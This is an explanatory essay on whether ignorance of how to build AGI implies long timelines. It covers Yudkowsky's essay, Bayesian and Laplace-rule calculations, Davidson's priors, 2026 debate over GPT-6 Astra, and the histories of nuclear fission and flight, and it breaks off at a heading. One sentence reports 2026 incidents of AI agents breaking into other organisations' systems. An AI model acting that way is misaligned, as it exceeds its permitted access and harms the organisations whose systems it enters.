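# Why not knowing how to build artificial general intelligence is weak reassurance, and how suddenly it could arrive

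## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the great majority of human intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI and several other companies say they aim to build it, and experts disagree about when, or whether, they will succeed. Many people are reassured that nobody knows how to build AGI. They reason that it must therefore be a long way off and that preparing for it can wait. Critics, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2017 essay, reply that not knowing how to build something is a poor guide to how soon somebody will build it.

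### The inference and the reply

Written out in steps, the comforting inference goes like this:

1. Nobody has a working design for AGI.
2. If nobody has a working design for a technology, that technology is far off.
3. So AGI is far off.
4. If a technology is far off, nobody needs to prepare for it yet.
5. So nobody needs to prepare for AGI yet.

A working design here is a method that people know in enough detail that following it would produce AGI, leaving only cost and effort. Civil engineers have a working design for a suspension bridge over a wide river even if no one has paid for the bridge. A research programme is less than a working design, because a laboratory can have money, staff and a promising idea and still not know whether the result will work.

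"Far off" is a claim about timelines. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, best given as a spread of probabilities over years, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2080 (invented figures). Someone who calls AGI far off puts very little probability on the near years. That is a much stronger claim than saying one doesn't know the date, because someone who doesn't know the date will leave some probability on the near years too.

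The second step carries most of the weight, and it isn't a foolish thing to believe. One would expect a project with many unsolved problems to take longer than a project with none. Critics quarrel with how much the step asks of that expectation. Their reply also runs in steps:

6. People often lack a working design for a new technology until shortly before it first works.
7. So one would expect to find nobody with a working design if AGI were far off, and one might well find the same if it were near.
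8. An observation that fits two possibilities about equally well is weak evidence for either.
9. So the lack of a working design is weak evidence that AGI is far off.
10. If AGI might come soon, if being unprepared would be very costly, and if useful preparations take time, then some preparation can be worth its cost before anyone knows the date.
11. All of those conditions hold.
12. So some preparation can be worth its cost now.

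Steps 6 to 9 concern timing and steps 10 to 12 concern action, and a person can accept either set without the other. Someone might agree that the missing design is weak evidence but still refuse to prepare, because they think nobody can usefully prepare for a machine whose workings nobody can describe. Someone else might be convinced, for reasons unrelated to the missing design, that AGI is probably forty years away, and still want to start preparing now because the preparations will take decades.

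Both halves of the argument, on timing and on action, appear in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page gives no date for AGI. It says that AGI might take another ten years or a breakthrough might come tomorrow, and that people who claim to know either way are claiming too much. It also says, "We need to be able to act from a position of uncertainty". Unlike the claim about timing, this call to act depends on the belief, also expressed in If Anyone Builds It, that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous. A reader who thinks AGI would be mostly harmless could accept the claim about timing and still see no urgency.

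The reply removes one reason for thinking AGI is far off, but none of the twelve steps includes the claim that it is near. Being unable to tell how far off it is isn't by itself a reason for calm, either. The blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the jump from having no idea what will happen to expecting that it will be fine.

### Soon, fast and sudden

"Soon", "fast" and "sudden" are three different claims about AGI, and any of them can be true while the others are false. People who argue about AGI often treat them as one claim.

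"Soon" refers to when AGI arrives. If AI systems improved a little every year, reached AGI in 2030, and then took another thirty years to get far beyond human ability, AGI would have come soon, but the process would not have been fast or sudden.

"Fast" describes the rate of change, and writers on AI mostly apply it to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable. Suppose AGI arrives only in 2075, but some measure of its ability then doubles every month for a year, ending about four thousand times higher. That takeoff is very fast, but it contains no jump if the measure's growth had been speeding up smoothly towards that pace for years beforehand, because each month's gain continues the earlier trend.

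An advance is "sudden" if it is a discontinuity, meaning a single advance far above the past trend. Researchers measure a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Suppose the best score on some test has risen by 2 points a year for decades, and in 2075 one new system raises it by 40 points. The discontinuity is 40 ÷ 2 = 20 years. If scores then go back to rising 2 points a year, the advance was sudden, but it did not come soon and no fast takeoff followed it.

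The reassuring inference is only that AGI won't arrive soon. But someone who plans to wait until AGI is visibly close is also assuming, usually without saying so, that it won't arrive suddenly.

### Who thinks current methods are enough

Today's paradigm, or basic approach, is the large language model. Developers train such a model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attempts at tasks. As of late 2026, the main technical disagreement about AGI is whether this approach can lead to it.

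Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believes it can. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in 2026 he put himself at "70 to 80% there" and called it "extremely clear" that AGI would come within a couple of years. He expected it to be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but still able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), quoted Brockman's guess at when people would later say AGI was created: "I think it might be about this model". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Brockman passed on Huang's claim and added a looser one, that the AGI era might have begun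 with "this model, the last one, or the next one".

The company's own launch page was more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as "a new generation of intelligence" and claims that it "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 test, meaning that it scores about as high as the test allows. But the launch materials contain no formal claim to have reached AGI, as Business Standard pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

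ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit foundation ARC Prize, places an AI system in game-like environments that it has never seen. The system gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Human testers can solve all of the environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves its internal reasoning from one step to the next. The foundation called the result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the test has a narrow scope, with closed goals and fixed rules that the real world lacks.

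An earlier comment by François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, helps explain that disclaimer. In the spring, when the best models scored below 1%, he told reporters that any rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September, the foundation reported only progress towards AGI.

### Who denies it

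In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, accepted reports that Astra was "a genuine advance". He took some satisfaction in how it worked, because ARC Prize had found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, and he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of that sort. He wrote that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was more critical of Huang, complaining that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus posted his own ten-point definition, and Business Today reported that Astra met one or two of the points. His wider objection is to scaling, the practice of seeking better models through more data and computing power. He regards the past returns on scaling as an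 observed trend that no law guarantees will continue.

Much of this disagreement depends on what "AGI" means. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires both breadth and independence from human direction. ARC Prize defines it as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Earlier in 2026, Huang had used a far lower bar, an AI agent that produces an app briefly worth a billion dollars, and had put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

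Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object to economic definitions of AGI. They trace the older meaning through Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and they argue that later writers weakened the term as commercial incentives grew. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. None of the claims made for Astra amounts to a demonstration of AGI under the definition at the head of this section, which resembles OpenAI's but includes unpaid intellectual work.

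Yann LeCun's denial is broader because it concerns the method, so it would also apply to Astra's successors. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He has since left Meta to start AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how their surroundings behave. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. LeCun made the case again in November with a calculation, which the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 set out in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

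LeCun says a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word and about three bytes. That makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100, and it is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 115 terabytes. So a small child has taken in as much raw data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from text, and LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI. His conclusion leaves open what a system could do if it also learned from video or from acting in simulated worlds, and he thinks AI needs a system of this kind.

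He was arguing against confident predictions by others. According to CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI” tuyên bố*, Meta's head of AI had warned in the preceding days that AI would surpass human intelligence in little more than a year, and Elon Musk had made a similar prediction.

LeCun is also unworried about the dangers, for a reason that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports his view that the year's incidents of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems were "totally preventable" and came from badly designed containment.

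### How the comfort has changed

In its older form the comforting inference began from the thought that no one knew where to start, and critics such as Yudkowsky accepted as much; they disputed only what followed. In 2026 the president of a leading AI company says that there is a method and that most of the road is behind him. The first step, that nobody has a working design, is now in dispute itself. People who find AGI remote have accordingly come to rely on a different thought, that language models are a dead end:

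13. Language models, the approach that dominates the industry, cannot reach AGI.
14. So AGI needs a method that nobody has yet.
15. If AGI needs a method that nobody has yet, it is far off.
16. So AGI is far off.

Step 13 is a claim to knowledge, and LeCun gives reasons for it. Whether those reasons are good or bad, pointing out how little anyone knows about timing does not answer them. Step 15, however, restates the old second step. A reader can accept everything LeCun says about text and still ask why a new paradigm should take long to arrive, especially when he has founded a company to produce one.

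Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* revisits an older podcast interview in which Chollet called language models a dead end and estimated that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money away from other ideas. A delay of that length is compatible with AGI arriving in the 2030s or in the next century.

The phrase "language models" has also become harder to define. Astra wrote its own symbolic rules in ARC Prize's games. If a later system reaches AGI that way, Brockman could say that the current approach was enough, Marcus could say that it needed the ingredient he had always asked for, and both might have a point. As a result, people can no longer tell just by looking whether a working design exists. If Brockman is right, OpenAI may already have one, but nobody can confirm it until the method has worked.

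## What "nobody knows how to build it" tells us about timing

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", is mainly about why people put off acting. He thinks that no event short of AGI itself will make everyone agree it is time to act. He also gives several reasons to distrust people who conclude that AGI is decades away because they cannot see how to build it.

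### Why "I don't see how" is a poor clock

Researchers who can't see how to do something tend to say it is decades away. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how feels the same whether success is fifty years away or two. He notes that Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi were pessimistic about powered flight and nuclear chain reactions two or three years before they achieved them. He doesn't conclude that such pessimism means success is near, since people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

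A technology arrives when the best-informed people in the world work out how to make it, and an average expert may be years behind them without realising it. When such an expert says "I don't know how to do this", her statement is only indirect evidence of what the field knows. Yudkowsky adds that to know AGI is decades away, somebody would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to find. He doubts that anybody will know that much until nearly all the pieces have been found.

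Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go before a student in 2017 could match, in a week, anything the whole research community could do with neural networks at that earlier time. The most common answer was five years. So a person who judges the difficulty of AGI by how hard the work feels this year is assuming that future researchers will have this year's tools. The work will also feel hard every year, even in the last year before AGI, because companies pay leading engineers to do things that nobody can yet do easily. Yudkowsky sees the same feeling in Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in 1933.

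The argument about tools is weaker than it looks. The five-year figure is an estimate of how quickly a difficult task becomes easy, and it covers only tasks that researchers could already do in 2012, which building AGI was not. Better tools will probably also help with tasks that nobody can do yet, but the figure doesn't show how long those tasks take.

### The question to the panel

Yudkowsky argues that confident long forecasts usually rest on no model of AI progress. He describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, while two kept quiet. From the audience, he asked the panelists to name "the least impressive accomplishment that you are very confident cannot be done" within two years.

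After a silence, two of the panellists answered, rather tentatively. One feat was a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. (In "The cup wouldn't fit in the box because it was too small", "it" must be the box.) AI systems were then getting 50 to 60% of these right, and the panellist who named them was confident that none would reach 80 or 90% in two years. A few months later, researchers unexpectedly reported a large improvement. Scores were still below 80%, so the prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote, with a year left to run.

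He thought the panellists' silence was revealing, because a model good enough to rule out AGI for decades should easily have ruled out much smaller things for two years, and they should have had examples ready. He suspected that they had been saying what a respectable scientist was supposed to say. As further evidence, he cited a survey of AI researchers whose answers moved from 121 years to 44 when the question was reworded.

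The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* (2017), agreed with most of the essay but thought this part unfair. He argued that someone with a perfect model of AI progress could work out the chance of a dish-stacking robot within two years and still have no answer to Yudkowsky's question. To answer it, a panellist had to find the least impressive feat in an enormous set, which meant thinking of many feats, estimating a probability for each and comparing them. She also had to guess how confident "very confident" is and who has to be impressed. She had little to gain by answering, and she would look foolish if somebody achieved the feat the next year. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was also in the room, and naming a feat in front of him might have prompted his company to attempt it. Mowshowitz thought a pause followed by two tentative answers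 was about what one should hope for from people who were thinking.

He also denied that long-range forecasts must depend on short-range ones. A person might believe that each further step in AI will be much harder than the last, or that machine learning will master many tasks without ever becoming generally intelligent. Neither belief rules out much in the next two years. A reader of Mowshowitz's post compared this to climate science, where researchers can predict long-term trends but not the weather.

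The comparison with climate forecasting is limited. A climate forecast concerns an average over thousands of days, so errors about particular days largely cancel. The arrival of AGI is a single event, with nothing to average. A long-range forecast of it could still rest on a slow, measurable trend, such as the falling price of computing power, but the forecaster should be able to identify that trend.

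Another reader pointed out that if disappointing results would lead a forecaster to expect AGI later, impressive results have to lead her to expect it sooner, at least slightly. Otherwise she knows in advance that her forecast can only move later, and she should have moved it already. She can explain one success by saying that the task turned out to be easier than everyone had thought, but she can't explain every success that way.

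People do seem able to answer Yudkowsky's question when they have time and no audience. In August 2022, *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* put it to users of the online forum LessWrong. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. One user was about 90% confident that GPT-4, given the written rules of a new board game about as complex as chess, would play worse than an average human beginner. So the panel's silence is rather weak evidence that the panellists had no model. It is even weaker evidence about when AGI will come, since people can be right about a date for bad reasons.

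### A test with Bayes' rule

We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to quantify how little an expert's "I don't see how" tells us about when AGI will arrive. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that AGI will arrive within five years. (All the figures here are invented.) She then asks an expert, who says he sees no path to AGI. To revise her probability, she needs to know how often an expert would say this if AGI were less than five years away, and how often he would say it if AGI were further off.

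Her 10% estimate means that, out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what she knows, AGI is near in 100 and far in 900. If the expert sees no path in 90% of the near worlds and 99% of the far ones, he says so in 90 near worlds and 891 far worlds. AGI is near in 90 of those 981 worlds, or 9.2%, so his testimony lowers her estimate only slightly.

Now suppose an approaching AGI were easier to see, so the expert misses the path in only 50% of the near worlds. Then 50 near worlds remain alongside the same 891 far ones, and her probability falls to 50 ÷ 941, or 5.3%. If he misses the path in only 10% of the near worlds, her probability falls to 10 ÷ 901, or 1.1%.

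In all three versions, the expert's ignorance is some evidence for a late date. How strong that evidence is depends almost entirely on how visible an approaching success would be. To get from 10% down to 1%, she would have to believe that experts would see AGI coming in about 91% of the cases where it was five years away or less. Anyone who finds the missing design very reassuring is committed to a similar belief, usually without having stated it. Yudkowsky is committed to something like the 90% figure, and he needs evidence for it too. His evidence is mostly a few historical cases, which he picked because they were surprising.

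Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed people also affects this calculation, because the same statement is stronger evidence from some people than from others. An academic with no access to the leading laboratory might miss the path in 90% of the worlds where AGI is near, while the head of research at that laboratory might miss it in far fewer. Asking a hundred outsiders adds little to asking one if they all lack the same piece of information, because they will all be wrong together.

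The 10% is a starting point that Bayes' rule does not supply. With the first pair of numbers, a person who starts at 1% ends at 0.9%, and one who starts at 40% ends at about 38%. If the expert's testimony is nearly worthless, both should roughly keep their original estimates.

### Waiting for a die to show a 1

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay used a die to show how a forecaster could do everything right and still have no warning. If someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls. Because each roll is independent, the expected wait is still 20 more rolls after 30 without a 1, and even just before the roll that produces the 1. A forecaster who always predicts "about twenty more rolls" will therefore be wrong by nineteen the last time. She could have predicted this error from the start, but she could not have made a better forecast.

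An event's hazard rate is the chance that it happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet. The die has a constant hazard rate of 1 in 20, or 5% a roll. The average wait for a 1 is 20 rolls, but the chance of getting one within five rolls is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and within fourteen rolls it is better than even.

If AGI had the same 2% chance of arriving each year until it arrived, the expected wait would be fifty years, and the chance of AGI within five years would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or just under 10%. So someone who expects AGI in fifty years and someone who sees a one in ten chance of it in the next five might hold the same opinion, although only the first forecast sounds reassuring.

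AGI may not be much like a die, because most engineering projects have parts, and the hazard rate rises as people finish them. Suppose AGI needs three discoveries, one after another, and each takes an average of twenty years. The expected wait is sixty years at the beginning and twenty once two have been made. Anyone who knew that AGI needed three could tell it was getting closer. Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows the number. After the next breakthrough, he writes, people still won't know how many more they need, and will be as uncertain as before.

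The die also differs from AGI in a way that helps the sceptic, because we can count a die's sides but don't know the hazard rate for AGI. If someone has rolled a die of unknown size for seventy years without seeing a 1, it probably has a lot of sides. Seventy years of research without AGI similarly suggests that the hazard rate is low.

### Seventy years of failure

This is a serious objection because it uses the history of AI research as evidence for a long wait. People commonly date the field from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. AGI has been one of the field's central aims from the start, and researchers have failed to build it for seventy years.

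The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this. It assumes that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that at first every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* attempts with *s* successes, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). This amounts to counting one extra success and one extra failure before the first attempt.

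With seventy failed years and no successes, the probability of AGI next year is 1/72. If that year fails too, the figure for the following year is 1/73, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves 10/81, or about 12%, for AGI within ten years.

Past failure has lowered the estimate a lot. In 1956 the same rule would have given a 10/11, or 91%, chance of success within the first ten years. But 12% is still too high to ignore, and further failure lowers it slowly. Under Laplace's rule, the ten-year chance would not fall to 1% until researchers had failed for 989 years in total.

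The 12% deserves little trust, however, because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year, which nobody should have believed about a project as ambitious as AGI. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He asked what a person should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and each year heard only how much effort was going into AI and that there was still no AGI. His definition of AGI was demanding: software that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

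His main change was to replace the 50% with a much lower chance of success on the first attempt. He based his estimate on several groups of past cases. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and estimated a 25% chance of success within a century after allowing for the failures missing from the list. Another was notable mathematical conjectures, where the chance of an open one being settled in a given year is about 1 in 170. He called all these arguments "fairly weak", settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and used 1 in 300 as his central figure.

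Davidson also had to decide how quickly repeated failure should lower the estimated chance of success. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), from the research group Epoch AI, illustrates the choice with someone who gives the first attempt a 1 in 100 chance of success and then sees 100 failures. Under Davidson's preferred setting, her estimate for the next attempt falls to 1 in 200. Under another setting, which suits someone who was very sure of the difficulty beforehand, it falls only to 1 in 110.

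Davidson started from a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, counted 64 failed years up to 2020, and got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Almost all of the scepticism in that estimate comes from the starting chance, and the failures add little. In 1956, the same method would have given AGI a 3.2% chance in the first ten years (10/309). After seventy failed years, it gives a 2.6% chance for the next ten (10/379). If a project seemed likely to take centuries, seventy years without success is about what one would expect, so it is little reason to become more pessimistic.

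### Allowing for growing effort

Counting years treats 1960, when very few people worked on AI, as equal to a year in which many thousands did. Davidson therefore tried two other ways of counting attempts. In one, each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI counts as an attempt. Judging by AI's published papers, he estimated that the field was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. Faster growth means more attempts each year, but also more failures so far. With his central figures, the attempts still to come outweigh those failures, and the chance of AGI by 2036 doubles to 8%.

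In the other, each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system to date counts as an attempt. The price of computation had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion since 1956. Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and he allowed for developers spending anything from $100 million to $100 billion on the largest system by then. This brought the central estimate to 15%.

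| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, ignoring failures before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The figures are Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020. The last column addresses the objection that researchers have already failed for decades. Computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable around 2000. If AGI needs roughly that much, researchers in 1960 had no chance of building it, and their failures are little evidence of how hard it is to build with enough computing power.

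Davidson averaged over many versions of the model, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. The lower figure applies to somebody in 2026 who accepts his model and ignores what AI systems can now do.

According to Davidson, the long failure to build AGI is a good reason to distrust very confident short timelines, but it can't by itself justify a probability much below 5%. Anyone who goes lower must have expected, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, and needs an argument for that expectation. LeCun's calculation about text and eyesight is at least an attempt at such an argument.

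Many people have criticized the model, including Davidson. It leaves out evidence of how close AI has come to AGI, which he admits some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made the model's near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. That reason has weakened since, and a reader impressed by recent systems could argue that the omission now makes the figures too low. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the whole framework useless, arguing that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" that could be given a probability.

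This objection is partly right, since nobody made a distinct attempt at AGI in 1957 that might have succeeded. Davidson also tried a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave AGI almost no chance in the early years, but after about fifty years its yearly figures were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The figures were close because neither version includes any information about how many steps remain, and as far as the person in isolation knows, there may be only one. The results therefore depend much less on the assumption of yearly attempts than on the 1 in 300 figure, which is a judgement call.

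A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, Davidson's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a bolder conclusion from the growth of the field. If the number of people who wonder about AGI's timing keeps doubling until it arrives, about half of everyone who ever wonders will do so during the last doubling. Someone wondering today should therefore expect AGI to arrive soon. But anyone who reasoned this way in 1970 would have been misled. The argument also requires people to treat themselves as random draws from a population that includes future people, and philosophers have never agreed on whether that is legitimate.

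### Is an approach easier to see now?

Sarah Constantin, who was working on applied machine learning when the essay appeared, wrote a reply to it. She thought AGI was probably further away than Yudkowsky did. She agreed that there would be no fire alarm, but disputed his argument about the best-informed people. A secret laboratory might always be far ahead of anything in print, she wrote, but this "doesn't seem probabilistic enough", because absence of evidence is still evidence of absence, even if it is weak.

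When she read new papers from the leading conferences, AI's performance surprised her by being good about as often as by being bad. If hidden research had been far ahead of published research, she wouldn't have expected such an even split, unless the people hiding it were more strategic than people usually are. This is the right kind of reply because it gives a reason to think that an approaching AGI would be visible. But it is only evidence against a large secret lead in 2017, and doesn't address whether someone might make a discovery the following year.

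Constantin admitted that when people pressed her for dates, her guesses contradicted each other. She thought that AGI would need new ideas and couldn't say how long those would take. She was confident only that AGI would not come in five to ten years using only concepts already published in 2017. That window closes in 2027. One of her reasons was that AI systems were very poor at applying what they had learned on one problem to another. GPT-6 Astra's scores on games it had never seen are evidence against that reason, though the games are far tidier than the real world.

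If researchers reach AGI by enlarging today's systems, outsiders are better placed to see it coming than they were in 2017. Anybody can pay to use a leading model, and independent testers such as ARC Prize publish scores on the day of a launch. A company that needs enormous computing power must also raise money and construct buildings, which is hard to do in secret. In his essay, Yudkowsky gave a good deal of weight to the possibility that AGI would come from a project like the wartime atomic bomb programme, with little for outsiders to see until the end. That kind of secrecy is harder to imagine for a project that depends on selling subscriptions.

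Still, outsiders mostly see results. A company with a better method has a commercial reason to keep it secret, and testers can only examine a model after somebody has trained it. Spending is also an ambiguous sign. It shows that investors are hopeful, but they may be wrong. And if Davidson is right to count attempts by computing power, heavy spending raises the hazard rate as well as making the work easier to watch. Watching results and spending doesn't help much if AGI comes from a small group's new idea, which is what LeCun's company hopes to produce.

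The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule started from an expert who sees no path, but in 2026 Greg Brockman says he sees one. If an expert sees a path in 50% of near worlds and 1% of far ones, as assumed earlier, a single claim like his would raise a 10% probability to 85%. But the 1% was meant for an expert with nothing to gain, and companies that need to raise a great deal of money have a reason to make such claims early. If people who run AI companies would make the claim in 30% of far worlds, the probability rises only to about 16%, which is probably the better estimate.

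## Historical cases: nuclear fission and powered flight

Yudkowsky bases his claim that success looks the same from two years away as from fifty largely on the histories of the nuclear chain reaction and the aeroplane. Writers on AI often tell each history in a single sentence. The fuller accounts still support his claim, but less strongly than the short versions suggest.

### From "moonshine" to the first reactor

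On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". At the time, physicists split atoms by firing protons and other charged particles at them. Nuclei repel such particles, and even among fast ones only about one in a million hit a nucleus, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. If each hit released a hundred times the energy of one proton, the experimenter would get back only a ten-thousandth of the energy put in. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr were also doubtful. Nobody knew how to make one split atom split the next.

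Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in the London newspapers. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he was still thinking about it when he stopped at a red light. As he crossed the road, he realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons carry no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them.

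Szilard now knew how a chain reaction could work but not which element could sustain one. His first candidate was beryllium, which seemed unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. In 1934 he applied for a patent that described a chain reaction and the critical mass it would need. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about a war with atomic bombs, so he later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The application mentioned uranium as an unstable element, but Szilard was relying on beryllium. He thought of testing all ninety-two elements but couldn't interest other physicists in the idea.

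In Rome in 1934, Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and concluded that he had made new elements with 93 and 94 protons, as *Nuclear fission and fusion in a random-walk model* (2022) recounts. He had actually been splitting uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested at the time that the nucleus might be breaking into large fragments, but few physicists took notice. According to the Nuclear Museum, the thin sheet Fermi had placed over his uranium to block other radiation also blocked the fragments. Paul Scherrer, in Zurich, saw fragments coming from thorium but decided that his Geiger counter was faulty. Fermi won the 1938 Nobel Prize partly for his "new radioactive elements", according to the citation reproduced in *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024).

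By then Szilard had given up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw his patent, because he couldn't make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann carried out the chemical separations that revealed fission. Szilard heard the news in January and telegraphed to cancel his letter. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he wrote that the discovery revived "all the hopes and fears" he had had in 1934 and 1935, although he expected nuclear power to cost too much. Yudkowsky could have used Szilard as his example instead of Fermi, because Szilard had probably thought about chain reactions for longer than anyone else alive, and he gave up on them just as fission was discovered.

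A physicist interviewed for Web of Stories remembered that at the end of January 1939 nobody yet knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus released extra neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons after one afternoon's work at Columbia University. Fermi, who had moved to Columbia, found them in a separate experiment. A French group published the same finding in *Nature* on 18 March, so any physicist with access to a library could learn that a chain reaction might be possible.

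The first self-sustaining chain reaction took nearly four more years. Uranium also absorbs neutrons without splitting, and *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) describes avoiding those losses as a major problem. For a while in 1939, Fermi and Szilard thought that uranium in water would work, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out their mistake. In July Szilard calculated that graphite was more promising. Fermi's team achieved the reaction in Chicago in December 1942, in a pile of graphite and uranium.

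### What Rutherford meant

Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on his exact words, and reports of them differ. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes him from *The Times* of London as saying that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". The post argues that "this way" meant the proton beams of a new accelerator built by John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton. If so, he was right, and the claim still holds. Today in Science History cites the same day's *Times* for a different wording. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), an agency report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, was much broader, saying that experiments had proved the hope of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine. A 1939 biography, quoted by the editors in Szilard's reminiscences, has Rutherford say that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial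 use, a forecast that failed within about twenty years.

The historian John Jenkin has a third reading, which the blog post summarises. He thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might one day release the atom's energy, and deliberately played down the prospect to delay a terrible new weapon for as long as possible. Some other evidence fits this reading. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes Rutherford as afraid that the energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace. In the Herald's *Radio Activity*, an interviewer asked him about Wells's novel when it was new, so he had long known of the idea of atomic bombs.

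Jenkin's reading is hard to test because Rutherford would have left few records of an opinion he was hiding. If Jenkin is right, the speech is a reason not to take experts' public statements at face value, but it isn't evidence of what experts can foresee. Rutherford is an example of an expert who missed what was coming only if he used the broadest wording and meant it.

### Fermi's 10%

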